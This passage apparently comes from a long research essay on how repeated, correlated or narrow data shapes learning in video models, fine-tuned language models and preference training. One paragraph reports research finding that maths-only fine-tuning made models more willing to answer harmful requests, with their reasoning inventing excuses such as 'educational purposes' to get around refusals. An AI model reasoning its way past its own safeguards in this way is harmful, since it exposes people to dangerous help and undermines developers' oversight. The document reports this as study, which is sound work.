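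When a network trains on video frames in order, consecutive batches produce nearly the same correction. *Momentum*, a common training technique, bases each change to the network on a running average of recent corrections. This smooths out noise when the corrections point in many directions. But if the camera stays on a red chair, the corrections mostly agree, and momentum can push the network too far towards settings that work only for that scene. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, networks that learned from 24 hours of ordered video did much better with a training procedure that didn't use momentum.

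Han and colleagues, in their earlier study of streaming video, tried to remove the repetition directly. Let g be the new correction and c the running average of recent ones. Their procedure replaces g with

u = g − (g·c / c·c) c

which is the part of g at right angles to c. If the new correction mostly repeats the old ones, little is left and the network barely changes. If it points somewhere new, nearly all of it survives.

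They tested the procedure by further training a network, already trained on ImageNet, on one ordered pass through the Venice walk. They measured how well the network could classify a photograph by finding the most similar labelled ones. Accuracy fell from 74.4% before this training to 1.8% with the usual procedure and 51.8% with the new one, so the new procedure prevented most of the loss but not all of it. Networks that started from scratch learned very little with either procedure.

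*I Have a Stream* locates the problem somewhere else. Its researchers used a simpler method, which hides three-quarters of each picture and trains the network to fill in the gaps. They trained networks on the same frames of a 12-hour walk through London in three arrangements, then fine-tuned the networks and tested how well they marked regions in street scenes:

- With frames in random order, the larger of two networks scored 67.8.
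- With frames shuffled once and then fed through a sliding window, it scored 68.8.
- With frames in their original order, it scored 58.2.

In the second arrangement, each batch shared nearly all its frames with the one before, but the frames within a batch were varied. The network did well, so similarity between batches didn't explain the low score in the third arrangement. The likely cause was that each batch there consisted of near-duplicates.

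Han and colleagues' results with short videos suggest the opposite. Each of their batches contained 512 clips. Accuracy at recognising actions was 9.5% when a batch took one clip from each of many videos and the next batch took the following clips from the same videos. It was 16.4% when each batch contained successive clips from fewer videos, and 19.0% when the clips were shuffled. Accuracy was therefore lowest when each batch was varied but resembled the batches before and after it. The two studies used different methods and tests, and nobody has reconciled their results. *I Have a Stream* also tested Han and colleagues' procedure, with mixed results. The procedure lowered the smaller network's score on street scenes from 61.3 to 58.3 and raised the larger one's from 58.2 to 60.6.

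Better training can make up for the disadvantage of showing frames in order. *I Have a Stream* randomly skipped three-quarters of the frames in each window, altered colours more strongly and focused on parts of the picture where something had moved. With these changes, the larger network scored 69.0 on ordered frames, slightly more than the ordinary method scored on shuffled ones.

No such adjustment can supply scenes the camera never recorded. The next table shows the results of giving the improved method more frames in different ways.

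| Training video | Score on street scenes |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 69.0 |
| The same 12 hours with four times as many frames per second | 65.2 |
| The same 12 hours, watched four times | 71.7 |
| 50 hours, including new walks | 73.8 |

Extra frames from the same moments made the score worse. Repeating the video gave a little more than half the benefit of a similar amount of new video. To check whether the gain came only from the last city in the longer stream, the researchers added that city's video to the 12-hour walk. The score rose only to 69.4.

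Their longest stream joined 58 videos into 95 hours, or about 1.28 million frames at the rate they used. ImageNet has almost exactly that many photographs, so the two can be compared with the number of images held fixed. They trained an ordinary network on ImageNet for the same number of steps. With small networks, training on the stream gave better scores for marking regions in both street scenes (68.0 against 65.9) and more varied scenes (29.5 against 28.5). With larger networks, ImageNet gave better scores in both (75.2 against 74.0 and 39.8 against 36.5). Its lead was widest on the scenes least like a city walk. The larger network may have made more use of ImageNet's variety, but the training methods also differed.

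### Knowing this room or knowing rooms

A network that learns from video frames in order can also perform very well in its current surroundings without learning much that applies elsewhere. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* separately measures *adaptation*, which is performance on the video the network is learning from, and *generalisation*, which is performance on other videos.

In one task, a network labeled the objects in upcoming frames of indoor video. With its parameters updated after every step, it scored 0.457 out of 1 on its own stream and 0.251 on new videos. Accumulating corrections and updating only every 16 steps lowered its score on its own stream to 0.302 but raised its score on new videos to 0.280. Networks that were updated too often sometimes labeled objects that weren't in the new scene, apparently because they had adapted to rooms that contained those objects.

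Earlier training on varied, shuffled clips helped the network on both its own stream and new videos, much as pretraining did in the robot experiments. Its score on its own stream rose from 0.177 without any pretraining to 0.390 with it, and its score on new videos rose from 0.188 to 0.313.

The researchers also tested a program that did not use the images and just repeated the most common recent label at each position. When predicting one step ahead, it scored 0.547 on the stream, better than any of the networks, because most of a room stays the same from one moment to the next. On unrelated scenes, it did no better than guessing.

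An assistant that spends months with one family could score well for the same reason. If the father usually cuts up the child's meat, the assistant can predict that he will do it again without understanding what he wants. Later recordings of the same family would test that understanding only if they included occasions when something had changed, such as the first dinner after the child learned to use a knife.

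### From recognising a scene to judging it

To learn a goal from video, a system has to judge whether an outcome is the one that somebody wanted. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, used a small amount of robot data and a broad collection of videos of people to train a network to decide whether two videos show the same task. With the network as its reward function, a robot could choose the actions whose predicted results best matched a video of a person doing the task. Training on the varied human videos helped the network work in environments and on tasks that the robot data didn't include.

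This method works well with varied videos. Two videos of people closing drawers in different kitchens share little besides the closing, so training on them pushes the network to ignore the room, the hands and the camera angle. Training on a hundred videos from one kitchen would do this much less.

But the training labels describe what happened, not why. A father might cut up his child's meat to get the child to eat or to stop the complaining, and the label would be the same. If every clip ended when the meat was cut, adding a thousand families would not separate these goals. A longer recording of one family might, because it could show the child no longer complaining but still not eating. If the father then kept coaxing the child to eat, he probably cared about the meal. To tell such goals apart, the learner needs recordings that continue past the end of the task.

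The video experiments described here tested objects, places, distances and physical actions, but no moral or social concepts. A network may be able to score well on these tests without any information about how people treat one another. Venkataramanan and colleagues blurred every face they could detect in a video of a walk through Amsterdam and trained another network on the result. Its accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 45.4% for the network trained on the original video. Blurring the faces would probably have made it harder for a network to learn to tell comforting someone from restraining them.

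Large, varied video collections may leave out this kind of evidence on purpose. Amirian and colleagues' dataset contains 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people, so it is far more varied than any single family's recordings. But to protect privacy, its automatic filters remove children and any footage that clearly shows another person's face. They also keep only the parts where the wearer's hands are doing the named task. A learner could see thousands of ways to use a knife in such a dataset but hardly ever see a parent put one down to comfort a child.

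## Fine-tuning experiments: repeating examples or adding new ones

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that a language model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on three reasoning tests after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. By the formula for groups, the repeats should have added nothing, because an exact copy of an example is perfectly correlated with the original. In the video experiments, by contrast, repeating the same walk had helped less than adding new footage.

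### Four hundred examples against 51,200

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, none of which had yet been trained to act as an assistant. Each example was a question with a long worked answer from another model. The questions covered mathematics, programming, following instructions and general conversation. The datasets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples, and each one contained all the smaller ones. The model's parameters were updated after every example, so the number of updates was the number of epochs times the number of examples. The main comparison kept the number of updates at 51,200.

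The researchers chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to suit a single epoch on the largest dataset, and used it for every other run. If anything, this choice favoured the largest dataset.

The tests were two years of the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table gives the average scores. The last column is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly in its own training examples.

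| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Scores stopped rising at about the time a model had memorised its examples, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using memorisation as a signal to stop training. The usual signal is a rise in *validation loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts examples held back from training. Stopping at that signal here would have ended training much too early, because test scores were still improving as validation loss rose.

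Memorisation shows when further repetition has become useless, but not how many different examples to collect. Too much repetition can also make a model worse. Qwen3-4B did best with eight epochs and had lost most of its gains by 128.

### What the model learned from repetition

Much of the improvement came from the models finishing more of their answers. They could write up to 30,000 tokens per answer, and an answer that reached the limit unfinished counted as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs.

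Kopiczko and colleagues looked more closely at GPQA, where each model made 792 attempts. After one epoch on 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B finished 244 answers and got 43% of those right. After 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, it finished 781 and got 41% right. The number of correct answers tripled, from 105 to 317, although the finished answers were no more accurate. Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to have come from learning to finish answers. However, the model trained for one epoch may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case the additional epochs also improved reasoning somewhat.

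Whether the examples were correct mattered surprisingly little. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues sorted worked solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained Olmo3-7B on each group separately. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3% on GPQA, and the one trained on right answers scored 23.4%. The two models scored within three points of each other on both AIME tests. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, which may have made up for the errors.

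A worked solution contains facts about one problem, a way of working (try something, check it, go back) and a format that ends in an answer. These results suggest that repetition mostly strengthened the model's use of the format, and perhaps of the way of working. Kopiczko and colleagues lean towards the view that repetition draws out abilities the model already has, though they have no definite explanation.

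Part of the benefit of repetition might not come from what the examples contain. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial problems, such as discovering which six of 20 inputs determine a label. A network trained on 16,384 examples at every step solved this in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible examples needed more than 2,000. A small dataset with random labels sped up learning about as much as one with real labels, even though random labels carry no information about the problem. Liu and colleagues attribute the speedup to accidental imbalances in a small sample, which make some layers of the network grow faster and so help the others learn. Nobody has shown that this happened to Olmo3-7B, but gains from repetition may not all be knowledge gained from the examples.

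### The advice to find fresh examples

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They advise developers to add fresh examples and stop after about two epochs. They work for the company Baseten and fine-tuned models for four customers' tasks: security, leasing, customer support and documents.

With 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest by about the second epoch and then rose in every run. Doubling the examples to 10,000 and halving the number of passes kept the total amount of training the same and lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%.

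They were more concerned about the abilities the models lost. IFEval tests whether a model can follow many kinds of explicit instructions, such as a length limit. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the customer-support task, and 0.34 after eight. The score fell with more epochs in about half of the runs, most steeply on tasks that involved many instructions. In a single trial, eight epochs did more damage when the learning rate stayed high throughout than when it declined as usual, so repetition was not the only cause.

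The two studies' findings conflict less than their recommendations. In both, validation loss rose with repetition, but task performance did not worsen correspondingly. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, an AI judge applying criteria agreed with the customer rated the models trained for eight epochs at least as highly as those trained for two. Their clearest evidence for adding new examples comes from loss, which Kopiczko and colleagues found to be a poor guide to reasoning scores.

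The models also differed before fine-tuning. Kopiczko and colleagues' models couldn't reliably finish a long answer, so repetition could correct an obvious fault. O'Neill and colleagues' models already followed instructions well and could lose some of that ability. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting after repetition than after training on more data, but they used a knowledge test that compares the probabilities a model gives to each option. A model could do well on that test and still have stopped following instructions such as a request for three short paragraphs.

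A third experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, gave a larger model 640 updates on long mathematical solutions in three ways:

| Examples | Epochs | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
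| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

Training repeatedly on a small dataset worked better than training once on a large one, but training repeatedly on the large one worked best. That last run processed eight times as many examples in total, so its result doesn't show that variety alone made the difference. Instruction-following was also better after eight epochs than after one, which suggests that the performance losses O'Neill and colleagues saw depend on the model and the task.

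### New solutions to the same problems

Repeating an example keeps both the problem and the wording the same. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, separated the two. He took a model that already solved about 95% of a set of competition problems and trained three copies, for the same number of updates, on the model's own correct solutions to other problems. He then trained each copy further on material unrelated to mathematics.

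| What the model trained on | Straight afterwards | After ordinary instruction training | After a short, harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The third row is the most relevant to correlated data. Eight solutions to one problem are closely correlated, since they share the question and the answer, but training on them caused none of the damage that training on one solution eight times did. Slight variation within a few settings was enough to keep the skill stable.

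Five updates on new reasoning examples restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. Mixing a small share of the original solutions into a milder version of the later training prevented the loss. In repeat runs with different problems, the model that had seen repeated texts lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the model that had seen each solution once. Sheikh trained only small sets of added weights, and full fine-tuning might give different results.

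These models were being trained on something they could already do. When Sheikh taught a model a procedure it didn't know, a quick way to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, repetition did worse from the start. The model that saw repeated solutions got 37.9% of new problems right, compared with 66.3% for the model that saw each solution once. A model trained on fresh solutions to the same few problems scored in between, so for a new skill the number of different problems mattered as well as the number of different texts.

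A higher score after one training stage therefore does not always lead to a higher score after the next. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that eight epochs of fine-tuning gave better scores than two before reinforcement learning but visibly worse scores after it. Two epochs on half of the examples, however, beat one epoch on all of them in most of their experiments, both before and after reinforcement learning.

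### Earlier results on repetition and small datasets

Until recently, most research on repetition concerned pretraining, where developers worried about running out of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth. If U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, the repeated data is worth

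U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training for four epochs is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text, so the repeats are almost as good as fresh text. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16 times. Like the formula for groups, this one has a ceiling, but it is far higher than one would expect from exact copies. A network makes only a small correction each time it trains on a text, so it doesn't learn everything on the first pass.

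Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text, which agrees well with the older result. But in about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, heavy repetition left the model worse at predicting new text than one that had read the same data once. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving to the next also gave worse results than spreading the repeats out, much as video frames in their original order were harder to learn from than shuffled ones. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that repetition does more noticeable harm with code, medical text and Wikipedia than with some other material.

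The best-known early result on fine-tuning comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which turned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters into a capable assistant by training it on just 1,000 examples for up to 15 epochs. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gets almost all of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. They also found that validation loss didn't track the quality of the answers.

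LIMA, which is sometimes cited as evidence that a model needs little data, used 1,000 deliberately varied prompts. In a smaller test, 2,000 examples from the many Stack Exchange forums produced a better assistant than 2,000 from wikiHow's "how to" articles. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources differ in more than variety, but they also found that adding more examples without more variety brought little improvement.

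Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, training a small model on a single mathematics problem. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, though much of this gain came from putting answers in the right format. The model also generated new attempts at the problem throughout training and was rewarded for correct ones, so the setup was closer to Sheikh's model with fresh solutions than to repeated training on the same text. A single problem was enough because the model had already learned a lot of mathematics.

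### Which disposition does repetition strengthen?

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to respect people's privacy, and trains it on one conversation in which it declines to help a man read his wife's messages. The refusal fits the rule "protect privacy", but it also fits "stay out of marriages" and "refuse anyone who sounds jealous". Training on the same conversation 128 times provides no further evidence about which rule the developer intended. A second conversation, in which the assistant helps a married couple plan a holiday, would at least be evidence against "stay out of marriages".

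Training can still make the model more certain without new evidence. Sheikh measured how repetition changed his model's predictions, and most of the change came from places where it made the same choice as before with more confidence. If the model already leans towards the intended reading of the privacy example, repetition may be an easy way to make its behaviour more reliable. But repetition may instead entrench another reading if the model leans towards that one, and the model would still refuse correctly in every conversation like the first.

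LIMA offers a little direct evidence. Its training data included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, each with a reply that refused at least in part and explained why. The model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six out of ten malicious ones, and it was more likely to fail when the malice was implicit. Perhaps it had learned to refuse requests that sounded harmful without learning to infer what someone intended to do. With so few prompts, this is only a guess, but training for more epochs on the same 13 would be unlikely to fix the problem.

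Fine-tuning can also change a disposition that no example mentions. Ren and colleagues' models became more willing to answer harmful requests after training only on mathematics. Their written reasoning included excuses, such as that the answer was for educational purposes. The effect was much larger when the training solutions included long reasoning than when they gave only a summary and an answer, so the habit of reasoning at length seems to have carried over to finding ways around a refusal. More varied mathematics problems would not have shown the models where they shouldn't apply that habit.

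In the experiment with wrong answers, Olmo3-7B learned to produce better solutions because it could learn the form of a solution without relying on the conclusion. A model could similarly learn to sound like a careful moral adviser from examples that give bad advice. This would be harder to detect than wrong answers in mathematics, because moral questions seldom come with correct answers to check against.

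## Preference data: more judgements or more varied choices

A fine-tuning example shows a model what to do, while a preference comparison shows it only which of two responses somebody liked better. Preference data can therefore be narrow because the prompts resemble one another, or because the two responses are so alike that a choice between them reveals little about what the person values.

### Thirty-six comparisons from one ranking

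*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant that learned from people's preferences. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who ranked nine responses supplied 36 comparisons for a single prompt.

The researchers first shuffled the comparisons from all the prompts together. The reward model *overfitted* within a single pass through this dataset, meaning it learned accidental details of its training data and became worse at predicting new comparisons. When a contractor ranked nine responses, each response appeared in eight comparisons, so one pass trained the network on each response eight times.

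Those 36 comparisons contain much less information than 36 separate ones, which could provide up to one bit each. There are only 9! = 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so a ranking provides at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits. Many of the comparisons follow from others, because a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C. All 36 also share one prompt and one contractor, so many of them may be wrong if the contractor misreads the prompt.

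The researchers fixed the problem by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together and averaging them into one update to the network. The reward model stopped overfitting and predicted held-out comparisons much better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging keeps prompts with more responses from dominating the training because they generate more pairs. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

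Repetition had the opposite effect when the researchers in the same project fine-tuned the assistant for 16 epochs on demonstrations the contractors had written. Validation loss rose after the first epoch, but people's ratings of the assistant kept improving, much as in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. Demonstrations may mainly bring out a way of answering that the model already has, whereas a reward model has to score responses it has never seen.

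### How long a clip to show

Similar questions arise when people compare pieces of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. A network learned to assign a reward to every moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in two clips, the model takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

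1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame, as one would expect when neighbouring frames are so alike. In the robot tasks, matching the results from clips with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons.

Raters' time was the scarce resource. People took a while to work out what was going on in very short clips, but for longer clips the time they needed rose roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which time was still roughly proportional to length, so that raters spent little time getting their bearings or watching near-copies of frames they had already seen.

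A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, however long the clips are. Twenty comparisons of two-second clips could therefore provide up to 20 bits, while one comparison of forty-second clips, which uses the same amount of film, provides at most one. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, argue on similar grounds for many short segments over a few long ones, but in their experiments segments could also be too short. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that longer segments cover more of the agent's behaviour but provide information that is harder to use. If the only data is that someone preferred one forty-second clip, the learner has to infer which part of it they liked.

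Very short clips are a problem because people also judge what seems likely to happen next. Assmus and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal. A person would prefer a clip in which it approaches the goal to one in which it moves away, even if its average distance from the goal is the same in both. Value judgements depend at least as much on what comes next. If a two-second clip shows a mother taking a plate from her son, she might be punishing him or fetching him more food. Raters couldn't tell which, even from thousands of clips that all stopped at that moment.

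### More prompts or more responses

With language models, a developer can spend a fixed budget on more prompts or on more responses to each prompt. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that more responses per prompt worked better, although the argument for diversity seems to favour more prompts. They spread a fixed total of 48,000 responses over 24,000, 16,000 or 12,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two small models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, on either the best response to each prompt or the whole ranking. The table gives a reward model's average scores for the fine-tuned models' answers.

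| Model and training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 each | 12,000 prompts, 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, best response | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| LLaMA-7B, best response | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |

When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with an eighth as much data, four responses per prompt also beat two in all four rows. They suggest that a few prompts are enough to bring out behaviour a pretrained model is already capable of, and that comparing more responses shows more clearly which behaviour to bring out.

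But the budgets were equal only in the number of responses. Two responses make one pair and four make six, so the set with 24,000 prompts contained 24,000 comparisons and the set with 12,000 contained 72,000. By the same calculation as for InstructGPT, the rankings of four could hold up to about 55,000 bits, more than twice as many as the pairs. The rankings would also take more time to label in total if ranking four responses takes a person more than twice as long as comparing two.

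Song and colleagues started from a public dataset in which people had compared two responses to each prompt. They made the longer lists by adding responses from two other models, and used a reward model rather than people to rank them. A second reward model from the same open-source project scored the results. If both reward models gave higher scores to a certain style, extra responses would have given the fine-tuned models more chances to learn it. GPT-4's judgements of some of the answers agreed with the overall result, so a shared style bias is less likely to be the whole explanation.

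Song and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for the rows for training on the best response. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so the models had better examples to copy. These rows are therefore little evidence about whether a learner understands people's preferences better after seeing more alternatives.

The main limitation is that the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The smaller set of 12,000 prompts may have covered that dataset's range so well that the remaining 12,000 added little. In the robot experiments too, spreading a small number of demonstrations over more places eventually stopped helping. A test on unfamiliar kinds of request might have favoured the larger set of prompts.

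In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models on several widely used sources of preference data, covering summaries, answers to questions, helpfulness, harmlessness and general conversation. They also tested each one on the other sources. Training on a single source could make a reward model worse at predicting the preferences in the others. The sources differed in both prompts and people, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the loss.

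The number of prompts is also a poor measure of their variety. Song and colleagues therefore multiplied the square root of the number of prompts by the proportion of two-token sequences that were not repeats. The models' scores rose almost in a straight line with this measure, and followed it more closely than they followed the number of prompts. The researchers also compared 12,000 randomly chosen prompts with another 12,000, half of which they had selected for sharing little wording with other prompts. The second set did better in five of six comparisons, but always by less than a point. A measure of wording can also miss the variety that matters for values. Two requests for help with a eulogy might be very similar but share no phrases, and the same question, "Should I tell her?", could be about a surprise party or an affair.

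### Options that nobody offered

People can express a preference only between the options they are shown. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, while the agent was still playing badly, the reward model learned only part of what people wanted. In Pong, for example, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. More comparisons of this early play probably would not have helped much. The agents did better when people kept judging new clips as the play improved. This resembles DAgger, in which an expert labels situations that the learner itself reaches.

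Language models create a less obvious version of this problem, because they usually write the responses that people choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, someone who wanted a religious one can still pick a favourite, but their choice will show only which secular reply they prefer.

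To measure how often this happens, the researchers needed to know what people would choose if they had real alternatives. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

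The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose among four responses: one for each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and a Llama model's default answer. The researchers scored each choice from 0 to 1 along the relevant dimension and averaged each person's scores. The averages clustered around the middle, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four combinations of values.

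Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models' averages were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people surveyed fell in the region the models covered, meaning that they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. This figure doesn't measure how many of the answers people liked.

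The next step was to draw sets of four answers from a model, as developers do when they collect preferences. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and only 30% contained one that expressed survival values. In most cases, then, someone with traditional values could not choose an answer that expressed them, and adding raters or collecting more judgements of the same answers would not have changed that.

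### Why one model did better than 21

Developers usually draw candidate responses independently, with some randomness in the choice of each word. Suppose that each answer has the same probability, p, of expressing traditional values. The probability that at least one of four answers does so is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. But p differs between prompts, so some prompts would need many more answers.

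Adding more models would help if some of them had a much higher p, but all 21 leaned the same way, so sampling from them at random adds little variety. More randomness in the wording didn't reliably help either, because responses can differ in wording and still reflect the same values.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each answer depended on the ones before it, so one secular answer made another less likely. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*. The proportion of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the proportion with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't mention any of these values, so the model must already have been able to express them.

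Unlike video frames, which are positively correlated, the four responses are negatively correlated, so each is less like the others than a random draw would be. They are far from independent, but they are more useful than independent responses because they differ in ways that people can disagree about.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn from these choices. They took the prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset that was designed to represent varied people and values, and gave each prompt one of three sets of candidates:

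- independent answers from one Llama model
- the original answers, which came from 21 different models
- answers that one Llama model had written together to be different

GPT-4o then played the part of a person with a particular value and picked the response that best fitted that value. Zhang and colleagues used these choices to adapt two Llama models by four methods, and measured each adapted model's win rate, which is how often it expressed the value better than the original did. None of the methods worked well with either of the first two sets, including the independent answers from 21 models, and fine-tuning produced win rates close to the 50% expected by chance. With the deliberately different answers, which all came from one model, fine-tuning produced win rates of about 70% to 90%.

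This is strong evidence that narrow choices can prevent learning, since the prompts and the judge stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the models learned anyone's values, because GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results. A model could have succeeded by imitating GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer, however shallow. Even the improved method left out traditional answers in 40% of cases, and asking a model for diversity can produce only values it can express. A tradition nearly absent from its training text would probably be missing from its answers too.

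### How the cost grows with the number of values

Even when the choices are varied enough, a learner still needs enough examples of each value. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2024) calculated how many are needed with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model, without a separate reward model, to make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable than they were before training.

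Their theory represents each statement as a point in a space with many dimensions, as language models do internally. Each of K values has its own direction in this space. Statements that fit the value cluster around a point at one end, and statements that conflict with it cluster around a point at the other. The learner receives Q independent examples from each cluster. Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the share of new examples that it gets wrong is at most

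2KQ² × e^(−Q/45)

Bringing this bound below 5% takes about 880 examples per cluster with ten values and about 995 with 100. The number per cluster grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, but every value needs its own examples. The total therefore rises from about 17,600 to 199,000, slightly more than in proportion to the number of values.

Extra examples about one value can't make up for a shortage about another. In Im and Li's equations, the effect of one training example on another depends on whether they involve the same responses and on how closely their positions in the space align. In the theory, different values lie at right angles, so thousands of statements about avoiding risk would do little to help the model recognise compassion. The proof also requires the examples within each cluster to be independent, and 880 rewordings of one statement would not be.

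Im and Li checked their assumptions on a dataset of statements that express different personality traits and opinions, such as a preference for playing it safe. The model had to classify each statement as something it would or would not say. After they removed a component that all the statements shared, the directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular inside a Llama model. They then trained the model on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits. With more traits, it learned more slowly to separate preferred from rejected answers. In three models, the error on new statements rose almost linearly with the number of traits.

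The figure of 880 is not a recommendation for real datasets. The main theorem covers only one-word answers, equally common values and test examples from the same clusters as the training examples, and a bound of this kind can be much larger than the actual error. Agreeing with a statement about risk is also very different from acting cautiously. The useful result is that variety requires more data because each additional value needs new examples, though it makes the existing values only slightly harder to learn.

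### What pairs of options cannot reveal

InstructGPT's reward model gives each response one score, as if everyone had the same preferences. A more realistic model would let scores differ between people and represent which preferences tend to go together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that comparisons of two options can't show which preferences go together, however many are collected.

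Three possible replies to the person struggling with a loss are a prayer, a passage of scripture and secular advice. In one hypothetical town, half the people prefer both religious replies to the secular one, and the other half prefer the secular one to both. People are evenly split between the prayer and the scripture. In a second town, each person's liking for each reply is independent of their liking for the others. Every comparison of two replies splits 50:50 in both towns, so one comparison from each of a million people would look the same in either town.

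We can tell the towns apart by asking people to choose among all three replies. In the first town, half the people choose the secular advice and a quarter choose each religious reply. In the second, a third choose each reply. Among 100 people, the secular advice would get about 50 votes in the first town and 33 in the second.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the general result for a *probit model*, in which people's scores for the options follow a bell-shaped distribution with an average for each option and a correlation for each pair. The proportion of people who prefer option i to option j depends only on

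(average score of i − average score of j) / (standard deviation of the difference)

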